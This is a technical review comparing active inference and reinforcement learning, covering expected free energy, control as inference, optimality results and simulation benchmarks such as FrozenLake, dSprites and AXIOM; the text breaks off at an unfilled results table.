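# Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning: Whether They Differ, and Whether Active-Inference Agents Are Safer

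## What active inference and reinforcement learning say an agent does

Active inference and reinforcement learning are two mathematical accounts of how an agent, whether animal or machine, decides what to do. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes from psychology and computer science, and its agents learn from experience to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. Active inference comes from neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. Its agents have a probabilistic model of the world, and they perceive, learn and act to minimise a quantity that Friston calls free energy. Researchers have applied both frameworks to human choices, robots and simulated games, often to the same tasks. Since 2009, researchers have disagreed about whether the two theories differ in more than notation.

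### Reinforcement learning

The textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto gives the usual definition of RL as learning which action to take in which situation so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) adopt this definition in *Active inference* to compare the two frameworks. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" underlies the definition. It holds that having any goal means maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", a scalar being a single number. If that were true without exception, an active-inference agent's goal would also be to maximise some reward, and there would be little left to argue about. But RL researchers themselves have doubts. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan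 (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the dogmas of their field.

RL problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

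In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent sees observations that depend on the state, but not the state itself. It can keep a belief, a probability distribution over states, and update it by Bayes's rule after each observation. The belief summarises everything in the agent's history that is relevant to choosing an action, so beliefs can serve as the states of a larger MDP. The best policy for this MDP is the Bayes-optimal RL policy, which maximises expected reward while accounting for how future observations will change the agent's beliefs.

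RL algorithms differ in whether they use a model of the environment. A model-free algorithm such as Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state, and updates it based on what happens. A model-based algorithm learns how the environment works and uses that knowledge to predict which actions will lead to reward.

### Active inference

An active-inference agent starts with a generative model, a joint probability distribution P(o, s) over observations o and hidden states s. The model specifies how likely each state is and how likely each observation is in each state. If the agent plans, the model also specifies how actions change the state.

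The second ingredient is a way to form beliefs. Exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive, so the agent chooses an approximate belief Q(s) that minimises the variational free energy:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so F cannot fall below −ln P(o), the "surprise", which measures how improbable the observation is. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sign, which is correct three times in four, points left. The surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. An agent that leaves its belief at fifty-fifty has F = 0.837. If it raises its belief in left to 75 per cent, which is the Bayesian answer, F drops to its minimum of 0.693.

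Action needs something more, because the observations that a plan will produce do not exist yet. (A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions. Active-inference papers often call it a policy, which invites confusion with the RL term.) The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form, which for a single step is:

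G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)]]

C(o), the preference distribution, is a probability distribution that makes the observations the agent prefers more probable. The expected value of ln C(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high when the plan leads to preferred observations. The other expectation is the epistemic value, or expected information gain, which measures how far, on average, the new observation would move the agent's belief about the hidden state. For longer plans, G is summed over the steps. In the standard scheme, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).

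In active inference, an agent's preferences are prior expectations about what it will observe, and it acts to make those expectations come true. Reward has no separate channel. Sajid and colleagues treat it as one more observation, which an agent may or may not prefer.

### A one-step example

The treasure is again on the left or right with equal probability, but the sign is now perfectly reliable. With its one move, the agent can either stay in the dark, where it is certain to observe "dark", or read the sign. Its preferences are C(dark) = 0.4, C(sign says left) = 0.3 and C(sign says right) = 0.3.

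| Choice | −E[ln C(o)] | Information gain | G | Reward ln C(o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 | −0.916 |
| Read the sign | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | −1.204 |

The agent learns nothing in the dark, so G there is −ln 0.4. Reading the sign has a higher pragmatic term, −ln 0.3, because either message has a preference of only 0.3. But it also takes the agent's belief from fifty-fifty to certainty, and this information gain lowers G by ln 2 = 0.693, which more than offsets the difference. The active-inference agent therefore reads the sign, while an agent that looks one step ahead and maximises the reward ln C(o) stays in the dark.

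If the two messages always split the rest of the preference equally, the active-inference agent reads the sign whenever C(dark) is below one half, while the reward maximiser reads it only when C(dark) is below one third. So the two agents act differently only when C(dark) is between one third and one half.

G can also be written as the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, plus the average uncertainty about what one would observe in a known state. That uncertainty is zero for both choices here, so G is just the divergence, which is 0.916 for darkness and 0.511 for the sign, as before. The agent chooses the sign because an even spread over two messages is closer to C than the certainty of darkness is. Sajid and colleagues emphasise that an agent maximising reward spends all its time in the best state, whereas an agent matching a distribution visits outcomes in proportion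 to how strongly it prefers them.

An RL agent can also have reason to read the sign. Doing so lowers its expected reward by 0.288, but if knowing where the treasure is raised the expected reward from a later choice by more than that, an RL agent planning two steps ahead would read it. Wei stresses that the Bayes-optimal RL policy already trades exploration against exploitation in this way. The one-step case isolates the value that G assigns to information the agent will never use.

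### Control as inference

A neighbouring framework, control as inference, rewrites reward maximisation as probabilistic inference, and much of the argument runs through it. In the construction that Levine (2018) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, each time step of an MDP gains a yes-or-no variable that marks whether the action was optimal, with the probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). (To set it equal to exp(reward) one needs rewards of zero or less, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, since no probability exceeds 1.) One then supposes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent took. Where actions have certain outcomes, the course of events with the highest total reward comes out as the most probable. The resulting policy earns credit for randomness in its actions as well as for reward,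 and ordinary RL returns in the limit of infinitely large rewards. The exponential is a convenient choice with a cost: *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects that it can produce arbitrarily bad inferences about which actions are optimal, and agents that explore poorly. Exp(reward) plays much the same part here as C(o) does in active inference. Still, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, point to a difference in where the goals go. Control as inference keeps them in the added variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased, while active inference builds them into the model. And standard methods of this family have no explicit drive to reduce uncertainty about the environment, as Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*

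### Where the dispute began

The dispute goes back to Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), whose *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* questioned whether a theory of behaviour needs reward. They used the mountain-car problem, an RL benchmark in which a car must park high on a hill. Its engine is too weak for a direct climb, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather momentum. Friston and colleagues built a training environment with extra forces that carried the car to the goal. Over 16 trials, the agent watched itself move, without acting, and learned to expect that motion. Then they removed the extra forces and let it act to minimise free energy. The car backed up, swung forward and reached the goal, even against a simulated wind. The agent received no reward and computed no value function (the estimate of expected future reward that most RL methods rely on).

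The forces in the training environment were tuned to produce the desired states, so an obvious objection is that the environment was responsible for the result. The paper raises this objection and replies that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". That seems right about the agent's computations, but a designer must still specify what the agent should bring about. The paper also suggests that value, in its scheme, is simply negative free energy, which a sceptic can take as a sign that reward has only been renamed.

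They report another objection from friends and colleagues, who ask why agents that minimise surprise don't find a dark room and stay there. They reply that a dark room works only for a while, because hunger and thirst will eventually surprise the occupant. The 2009 agent minimised variational free energy and had no epistemic term. Expected free energy came later and provides a further answer. In the sign example, "dark" is the agent's single most preferred observation, but the agent still leaves it. It would stay if C(dark) were above one half.

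### Three positions

Some results support the view that active inference reduces to RL. If ln C(o) is treated as one reward and information gain as another, minimising G means maximising their sum. Wei formalises this with an MDP over beliefs and finds that the resulting agent approximates the Bayes-optimal RL policy. Even Sajid and colleagues grant that the contrast between rewards and preferences is in one sense a "false distinction", because a reward function can serve as a log preference and vice versa.

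The opposite view is that RL is a special case of active inference. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) make C proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is a number that sharpens the preferences. As β grows without limit, all the preference concentrates on the most rewarding states, and a plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward. This does not settle how far ahead the agent can plan optimally. In the sign example, multiplying the rewards by 2.5 before converting them back into preferences raises C(dark) to just over one half, so the agent stays in the dark, as the reward maximiser does.

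Others hold that the two frameworks have different objectives. *Active inference*, the comparison by Sajid and colleagues, takes this view despite the concession about preferences. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) adds that RL often treats information-seeking as an extra component, whereas active inference includes it in the same objective as the goals. Millidge and colleagues removed several apparent differences, for instance by making active inference choose policies instead of plans, and found that the only difference they could not remove was how the frameworks encode goals.

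Friston, Sajid and Thomas Parr co-wrote both the paper defending the special-case view and the one arguing that the objectives differ. This suggests that the positions are less opposed than they sound, and much of the disagreement is about what "reinforcement learning" means. If it means maximising the expected sum of a fixed reward for states and actions, active inference is not RL, because its objective includes information gain, which depends on what the agent already believes. But the name also covers a wider family of methods, including agents that plan over beliefs and agents that earn bonuses for novelty. It can also include convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) proves that minimising expected free energy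 under a fixed model is a convex MDP problem, so active inference is a form of RL on this wider definition.

The answer also depends on whether one compares objectives, algorithms or behaviour. In the sign example, the objectives differ whatever the preferences are, but the behaviour differs only for a narrow range of preferences. Different objectives don't necessarily require different algorithms, since Milosevic and colleagues minimise expected free energy through a series of RL updates. Da Costa and colleagues point out that active-inference agents always have a model of their environment, while many RL agents have none. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) likewise describes most practical active-inference agents as model-based. If such an agent outscores Q-learning, which has no model, we can't tell from the score alone whether expected free energy or the model is responsible.

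## What the mathematics shows about the difference

### Where the goals go

Control as inference is the part of RL closest to active inference, since in both an agent chooses actions by fitting beliefs to a probabilistic model. Comparing the two term by term shows which differences go beyond terminology. Millidge and colleagues started with three differences. Active inference selects fixed plans, while control as inference learns a policy. Active inference is formulated to handle partial observation, while standard control as inference assumes that the agent sees the state. The two also encode goals in different parts of the model.

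The first two differences could be removed. Adding actions to the active-inference model let the agent learn a policy and introduced a penalty for departing from a default way of acting, which control as inference already has. Millidge and colleagues also added observations to the control-as-inference model and derived a version that scores whole plans. The objectives still differed because the two approaches handle goals differently.

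Some algebra shows why. Leave actions aside, and let P̃(o, s) be a generative model with the agent's goals built in. The quantity to minimise is:

E[ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

One can split the joint distribution P̃(o, s) in two ways. Active inference splits it into P̃(o) and P̃(s | o), and puts the goals in P̃(o), which is then the preference distribution C(o). If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the result is G:

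−E[ln C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)]]

The other split is into P̃(o | s) and P(s), with the goals in P̃(o | s), the probability of an observation in a given state:

−E[ln P̃(o | s)] + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)]

The divergence now has a plus sign. Both agents minimise, so the first objective rewards a change of belief and the second penalises it.

The second expression is the objective for a variant of active inference with a biased likelihood. Restoring the term for actions and setting ln P̃(o | s) equal to the log probability that the action was optimal makes it exactly the objective of control as inference on MDPs. Moving the preferences from one factor of the model to another therefore turns active inference into control as inference. The match holds only for MDPs, because the preferences replace the part of the model that would otherwise describe what the agent sees.

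The penalty matters less in practice than in the algebra, because control as inference often fixes Q(s) to whatever the dynamics predict, which makes the penalty zero. Without that restriction, the agent plans as if it could change the dynamics by accepting a penalty, so it takes too many risks. The usual difference is therefore that active inference has a bonus for information and control as inference does not, so control as inference explores only through the randomness in its actions.

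Millidge and colleagues also report that their POMDP version of control as inference has a term that favours states with predictable observations, while active inference has no such term. But whether the term appears depends on how one writes G. When G is written as a divergence plus the average uncertainty about what one would observe in a known state, it contains the same term. The difference is that G also includes a reward for the entropy, or spread, of the predicted observations. In the sign example, the two equally likely messages have an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693, which is the entire bonus for reading the sign.

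Active inference and control as inference also differ philosophically. Control as inference fits the mainstream view in machine learning that perception should represent the world accurately and control should then use that representation. An active-inference agent instead plans with a model biased towards its own success, which raises the question of how it can also make the accurate predictions that planning requires.

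### Whether G follows from free energy

A common argument for the expected free energy, G, starts from the premise that agents minimise free energy. An agent can then consistently expect only that it will keep doing so, and should therefore choose the plan with the lowest G. If the argument works, curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, and designers don't have to add it separately. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reply in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the argument needs a definition of the free energy of future observations, and that G is not the natural one.

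Their own candidate, the "free energy of the future", keeps the formula for variational free energy and averages it over predicted observations:

Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in using the belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. Like variational free energy, it is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the expected surprise −E[ln P̃(o)]. G normally lies below the expected surprise, so minimising G does not force that surprise down. G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. The paper concludes that the epistemic term is in G "by construction", and that minimising free energy into the future does not require exploration.

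The paper also claims that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, because information gain appears in it as a penalty. The sign example suggests a weaker conclusion. For reading the sign, the information penalty is 0.693 and the other term, −E[ln P̃(o | s)], is 0.511, for a total of 1.204. For staying in the dark, the total is 0.916. These totals equal −E[ln C(o)] for the two choices, because the penalty cancels the information gain contained in the other term. With exact beliefs, and with preferences over observations, the agent is therefore an ordinary reward maximiser that neither seeks nor avoids information. This still supports the paper's main point, since such an agent has no curiosity.

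Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose a different objective, the "free energy of the expected future". It is the divergence of what the agent predicts from what it desires:

KL[Q(o, s) ‖ P̃(o, s)]

This formulation has two advantages. First, the agent keeps an accurate model for prediction alongside a biased copy that holds its goals, which resolves the problem of planning with a biased model. Second, once an observation is made, the objective, unlike G, becomes ordinary variational free energy, so a single quantity covers both perception and planning.

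The new objective has the same information-gain term as G, and the paper infers that agents minimising the two objectives will explore identically. But the new objective equals G minus the average uncertainty about observations in a known state, so it also favours noisy observations. Suppose the sign is broken and points left or right at random. Reading it yields no information, and G rises from 0.511 to 1.204. The free energy of the expected future is 0.511 for both the working sign and the broken one, because both give the same spread of messages. An agent minimising it would have no reason to prefer the working sign. The paper argues against the claim that minimising free energy requires G as the objective, but not against using G.

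Nuijten and colleagues offer a partial answer. They recover G from variational free energy by adding entropy corrections, and they prove that the rewriting is exact. Let θ stand for unknown facts about the environment, such as the layout of a maze, and let H be the average uncertainty about one thing given another. The corrections for each step are:

2H[o | s, θ] − H[next state | state, action] − H[o | s]

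One copy of H[o | s, θ] penalises ambiguous observations. The other, combined with −H[o | s], rewards novelty, which is the information an observation is expected to give about θ. The middle term favours keeping many next states possible.

This is not yet planning, because an agent that does ordinary inference on a model containing goals tends to be too optimistic. It can expect lucky events that its actions cannot bring about. A further correction, the uncertainty about the action given the previous state, removes this fault. Nuijten and colleagues took this correction from earlier work on planning as inference, and show that planning with G needs both kinds of correction.

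So G fits within the variational framework, and an agent can minimise it by passing messages through its model, much as it does in perception, though the corrections have opposing signs and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. But the objection in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* still holds. Without the corrections, minimising variational free energy on such a model gives KL control, an established method that gives an agent no drive to seek information. That drive comes from the corrections, and a designer needs a reason other than minimising variational free energy to include them.

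### When the two agents choose the same actions

Different objectives may still lead to the same behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues asked when an active-inference agent is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state at any time. Their proofs use the limit described earlier, in which β grows until all the preference lies on the most rewarding states. The researchers also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the state and that its inferences are exact.

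Under these conditions the standard scheme is optimal for an agent that plans one step ahead, but not for one that plans further. The scheme scores fixed plans, which cannot react to what happens along the way. Suppose one door leads at random to a red room or a blue room. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the red room, the right button gives 1 in the blue room, and the wrong button gives nothing. A second door leads to a certain reward of 0.6. A plan that goes through the first door must specify the button in advance, so its expected reward is only 0.5, and the standard scheme selects the second door. An agent with a policy can go through the first door, see the colour of the room, and press the button that gives 1.

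A recursive scheme that Friston and others call sophisticated inference fixes this. It scores each action assuming the agent will then choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit the scheme coincides with backward induction, the textbook method of solving the last decision first and working back, and is therefore optimal over any finite horizon. When several courses of action tie on reward, the agent picks one that keeps more future states open.

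These proofs rely heavily on the condition on preferences. As β grows, information counts for less relative to reward, until it can only break ties. The theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation when the information term, which sets it apart, has almost no weight, but they don't show how the agents compare when that term matters.

Wei takes up that case and compares the Bayes-optimal RL agent with two others. The naive agent has the same rewards and updates its beliefs as it acts, but it plans as if it will learn nothing along the way. The standard active-inference agent also plans this way, but it receives the information bonus. Wei finds that the bonus partly makes up for leaving future learning out of the planning.

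The evidence is a pair of upper bounds on how much reward each agent can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal one. Both contain a term that grows with the square of the planning horizon, and the bonus subtracts a term that grows only in proportion to the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus reduces the coefficient on expected information gain from 90 to 80, up to a shared constant. The improvement is modest, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the agent loses less reward. The proof also assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from seeking information for its own sake, and that every step provides an information gain of at least 2, whereas the sign can provide at most 0.693.

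Adding a second step to the sign example shows both the help and the distraction. After its first move, the agent must guess where the treasure is. A correct guess earns w, in the same units as ln C(o), and a wrong one earns 0. An agent that did not read the sign is right half the time, so it expects w/2, while one that read it expects w. Reading the sign lowers immediate reward by 0.288, so the Bayes-optimal agent reads it only if the gain of w/2 exceeds 0.288, which requires w to exceed about 0.575.

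| Agent | Reads the sign when |
|---|---|
| Naive reward maximiser | never |
| Bayes-optimal RL agent | w is above 0.575 |
| Standard agent minimising G | always |
| Recursive agent minimising G, if the bet's outcome reveals the location | w is above 0.575 |

The standard agent always reads because it plans as if the bet were a coin toss whether or not it has seen the sign, so only the first step affects its choice. If w is 1, the bonus corrects a mistake, because reading gains 0.5 and loses only 0.288. If w is 0.2, reading gains only 0.1, which is less than the 0.288 it loses. The bonus is 0.693 in both cases because it measures how much the agent learns, regardless of how useful that knowledge is.

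The recursive agent matches the Bayes-optimal one here because it will find out where the treasure is either way, from the sign or from the bet, so it earns the same bonus on both paths and the bonus cancels. If the outcome of the bet stayed hidden, the recursive agent would always read the sign as well. Wei therefore declines to call the recursive scheme an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. The scheme already accounts for future belief updates when it plans, and it adds the bonus on top.

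Nuijten and colleagues give a larger example where the bonus helps. In RockSample, a benchmark on a small grid, an agent can check whether a rock is good before sampling it, and sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average. Planners without the novelty term went straight to the exit and earned a reward of 1.00. The full active-inference planner checked the rocks first and averaged 4.01. A Bayes-optimal planner would also have checked them, because doing so leads to more reward later, but the experiment did not include one.

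### A reward that depends on the policy

Even if G is reward plus a bonus, folding the bonus into the reward function does not give ordinary RL. Milosevic and colleagues show why, for policies that respond to the current state and a model that stays fixed. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, since each visit adds a fixed amount. G consists of a linear part and the negative entropy of the visited states, which is convex but not linear, so minimising G is a convex MDP.

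If an agent chooses between two rooms and prefers them equally, only an even split between the rooms minimises G. No fixed reward makes that split the single best policy. If one room gives more reward, the best policy is to always go there. If both give the same reward, every split is equally good, including never visiting one of them.

A reward that changes with the policy does work. Milosevic and colleagues set the reward for reaching a state to its log preference minus the log of how often the current policy reaches it, so a state's reward is higher when the policy rarely visits it. The agent makes one RL update with that reward, limited so that the new policy stays near the old one, then recalculates the reward and repeats. Suppose it now enters the first room nine times in ten. The reward for the second room is then 2.197 higher than for the first, and the agent shifts towards the second.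 With the step size that the proof prescribes for a one-step problem, a single update makes the agent enter each room half the time. The two rewards are then equal, and the policy stops changing. For longer problems, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates.

This is consistent with Wei's writing G as a fixed reward, because Wei's reward is a function of the agent's belief about the state. A belief can carry information about how spread out the predicted states are, which a reward attached to individual states cannot capture. Whether active inference "reduces to" RL thus depends partly on what a reward can be a function of. The guarantee of convergence also requires the model to be fixed. When the agent refits its model to data collected by its own policy, Milosevic and colleagues prove only that, under a smoothness assumption, a further round would leave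 some combination of policy and model unchanged. They leave open whether the agent will reach that combination and whether it is stable.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim in the opposite direction, that any RL agent that satisfies the descriptive assumptions of active inference behaves identically to an active-inference agent with some implicit models of what it predicts and prefers. This shows that active inference can describe such agents, but not that they compute G or would perform better if they did. In this derivation the "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen given the agent's history, so one can infer them from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Decision theory is similarly flexible. Wei cites the complete class theorem, which on one reading implies that any choices are Bayes-optimal for a given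 reward function under some prior beliefs. When each framework can redescribe the other's agents after the fact, doing so is no evidence that either is more fundamental.

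## What simulations of the two kinds of agent found

Simulations can show whether the two kinds of agent behave differently on a given task. An agent may win because of its objective or its model, but also because the designers gave it knowledge that its rivals lacked.

### When the goal moves

Sajid and colleagues compared the two frameworks on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard RL test problem. The lake is a 3-by-3 grid, and the agent starts in a corner and takes at most 15 steps. One of two fixed squares holds a frisbee and the other holds a hole. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one, and reaching the frisbee scores 100. Each agent played 500 episodes in a row, and the researchers repeated this 200 times.

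Two agents were Q-learners, one of which acted at random a tenth of the time, while the other began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped. A Bayesian RL agent kept probability distributions over how its moves worked and where the reward was. To choose an action, it sampled 50 possible versions of the lake, solved each one and averaged the results. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent explores by acting on plausible guesses. One active-inference agent had a log preference of 4 for the frisbee's score and −4 for the hole's, and a second had no preferences.

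| Agent | Average score, fixed goal | Average score, goal and hole swap five times |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian RL | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, fading random actions | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

When the goal stayed fixed, the difference in performance between the active-inference and Bayesian RL agents was well within the margin of error. After the frisbee and the hole first swapped places, the active-inference agent recovered in one episode, while the RL agents did badly for about 40. The Bayesian RL agent took longer to recover with each further swap, because it stored the reward's location as a running count and the old counts kept accumulating.

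The active-inference agent's model already contained both layouts. It had 18 hidden states, one for each of the nine squares in each of the two layouts, so the agent could identify the layout after a single fall into the hole. The Bayesian RL agent had no variable for the layout and had to unlearn one location before learning the other.

A rough calculation shows how much this explains. Each episode is worth 0.2 points of the average. An agent that knows the two possible layouts, but not which one holds, must guess in the first episode, which lowers its expected score by 0.1 points, to 99.9. If it also falls in once after each of the five swaps, it loses another point and scores 98.9. The active-inference agent got almost exactly these scores.

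The information bonus could have little effect here, because finding the hole reveals where the frisbee is and vice versa, so both squares are equally informative, and the agent cannot learn the layout anywhere else. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) sets up a comparison of six planners with and without a drive for information, and treats how often an agent visits an informative cue as the most diagnostic measure. FrozenLake has no such cue, so a reward maximiser with the same two-layout model should do about as well as the active-inference agent. Sajid and colleagues concede that a Bayesian RL agent might match theirs "with additional design choices", and leave the comparison with richer RL agents open. Their result is good evidence that inferring a change is faster than relearning, provided the designer knows in advance what can change.

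### Matching rewards to preferences

In a second experiment the goal did not move, and Sajid and colleagues converted each set of rewards into equivalent preferences. Whenever the frisbee carried a positive reward, the two belief-based agents behaved almost identically. Average scores ranged from 99.74 to 99.89 for Bayesian RL and from 99.47 to 99.58 for active inference, and both agents took about three moves, the shortest route. When the hole carried a penalty and the frisbee carried no reward, both agents avoided the two squares where the hole might be and wandered until time ran out. They scored zero, as did the Q-learner.

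With no reward, the Q-learner went round in circles and never reached the frisbee. The active-inference agent reached it in 44.00 per cent of episodes and the Bayesian RL agent in 39.94 per cent. The paper argues that a scheme driven by reward can produce no meaningful behaviour in this setting. That fits the Q-learner but not the Bayesian RL agent, which kept exploring because its beliefs stayed uncertain. The scores are weak evidence that either agent was curious, since an agent moving at random would sometimes reach the frisbee too.

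Sajid and colleagues conclude that Bayesian model-based RL and active inference are implicitly equivalent when preferences replace rewards, and they regard RL as the limiting case of active inference in which epistemic value disappears. This agrees with the limit theorems of Da Costa and colleagues, but FrozenLake is a poor place to look for exceptions. Sajid and colleagues suggest that a maze with a noisy attractor and no reward might reveal a difference between the two agents.

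### Preferences learned from experience

In the final experiments, the agent could learn which outcomes to prefer. It began with equal counts for every outcome and added to a count each time it observed that outcome. The more often it had observed an outcome, the more it preferred that outcome.

Sajid and colleagues introduced the learning in stages:

1. The agent had no preferences and learned only which observations go with which squares. On its first outing it covered new ground without revisiting a square, and on later outings it tried new routes.
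2. The agent learned preferences but nothing further about the lake. In these runs an agent that reached the hole stayed there, observing it again and again, until the 15 moves ran out. Agents that met the hole first therefore came to prefer it and went back. Agents that kept finding the frisbee came to seek the frisbee.
3. The agent learned both. At first every square was attractive because it was new. As the novelty wore off, the learned preference took over, and after five episodes the agent went straight to the hole.

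By the paper's standard, the hole-seeking agent succeeds, because active inference requires only that an agent learn and maintain a consistent set of behaviours, whatever an observer thinks of them. The paper acknowledges that such "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable if the problem is to maximise a reward specified in advance.

The agents sought holes because of the rule they used to learn preferences. When the same kind of agent minimised G with a fixed preference for the frisbee, it went to the frisbee nearly every time. An RL agent should also learn to seek holes if its reward grew with the familiarity of an outcome, but standard RL takes the reward as given and so has no such rule.

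### When the information term backfires

Testing what the objective contributes requires two agents that differ only in their objective. Sajid and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind in the video game Doom, in which active-inference agents did better than copies without the epistemic term. Champion, Grześ and colleagues found the opposite in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, using agents built from neural networks.

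The dSprites task shows the agent an image of a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent must move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward depends on how close the shape is to the correct corner and is zero at the middle of the edge. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the reward is −1.

The researchers first trained one network to compress images into hidden states, another to reconstruct the images, and a third to predict the next state. They then added a critic, a network that estimates the long-run value of each action. In one version of the agent the critic estimated G, and in the other it estimated reward alone. When both versions took some actions at random, the reward-only version solved the task and outperformed three standard RL algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). The version that minimised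 G failed under every method of choosing actions that they tried. It came to choose "down" almost every time, which earns zero on average because the shapes start on the left as often as on the right.

The information term caused the G-minimising agent's low reward. When Champion and colleagues trained an agent on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added 1 per cent of the term, its reward fell sharply. Raising the weight on reward improved the G-minimising agent's score. With a larger critic and a weight of 1, the reward-only agent scored 1.0 and the G-minimising agent 0.09. At a weight of 1,000 the scores were 1.0 and 0.94, and at 5,000 they were 0.97 and 0.96. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes such a weight as an exchange rate between information and reward. In these simulations, the G-minimising agent scored highest when the weight made the information term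 negligible.

But the term in these agents did not measure expected information gain, which G averages over possible observations and subtracts. Champion and colleagues used an approximation that they trace to Parr and Friston and describe as typical of deep active inference. It compares the predicted state with a single belief formed after the next image and adds the divergence between them to G. The agent therefore does best by choosing actions whose results it can already predict, and repeating "down" makes it very good at predicting the results of "down".

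In the treasure example, where the sign is right three times in four, reading it should lower G by 0.131, the expected information gain. The approximation instead compares the fifty-fifty prediction with the 75 per cent belief that follows the message. This raises G by 0.144, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the sign rather than read it.

Champion and colleagues also tested the epistemic formula using small probability tables instead of neural networks. It rewarded gaining information in one setting and losing it in another, and they conclude that the right formulation for deep agents remains an open question. They note that an earlier deep agent by Fountas and colleagues solves dSprites, although they question how its G was derived and struggled to reproduce its training in a second environment. The objective therefore explains the collapse, but it was a faulty approximation to G.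 The experiment is strong evidence against that approximation but provides little evidence about exact expected free energy.

### Gains from model structure

Newer systems compete with strong RL algorithms on harder tasks. *Distributional Active Inference* states that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art RL, and presents an algorithm, DAIF, intended to change that. DAIF builds on distributional RL, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. It adds a compressed representation of states and actions, and an estimate of its own uncertainty about the returns.

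The experiments cover 19 control tasks: seven with soft robots, seven with simulated bodies such as a running dog, and five in which the agent receives only pixels. The most informative baseline is DTD3, which is the same agent without the active-inference component. DSAC is another distributional method, DRND adds an incentive to explore, and DrQ-v2 is designed for control from pixels. The table gives each algorithm's average rank by final return, where 1 is best.

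| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | – |
| Simulated bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | – |
| Control from pixels | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DAIF ranks first in all three groups and needs about 12 per cent more computing time than DTD3. But ranks do not show how large each win was, and the paper describes DAIF as comparable to the best rivals on the tasks where it does not improve on them.

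The comparison with DTD3 isolates the effect of the component DAIF adds, but that component is not expected free energy. DAIF has no explicit G and no separate term for information gain, according to the paper's limitations section. A simpler experiment suggests that the gains come from the compressed representation. In a grid world where position along one hidden dimension determines everything that matters, DAIF kept reaching the goal as the grid grew, while a model-based RL agent and a distributional RL agent failed. In a version with nothing to compress, the three performed similarly over long distances. Model structure is therefore the most likely explanation for DAIF's gains, and an RL researcher could adopt it without the free-energy framework.

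AXIOM (Heins and colleagues, 2025) plans with expected free energy. It learns to play simple video games from pixels without neural networks. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and a second sorts the objects into types. A third describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns when objects affect each other and when rewards follow. The model adds a new component when its existing ones explain an observation poorly, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components.

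Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games of their own, allowing 10,000 steps of play in each. The baselines were BBF, a model-free RL algorithm known for learning from little data, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the world. They also ran AXIOM without its information term. These are the average total rewards over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM, no information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
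|---|---|---|---|---|
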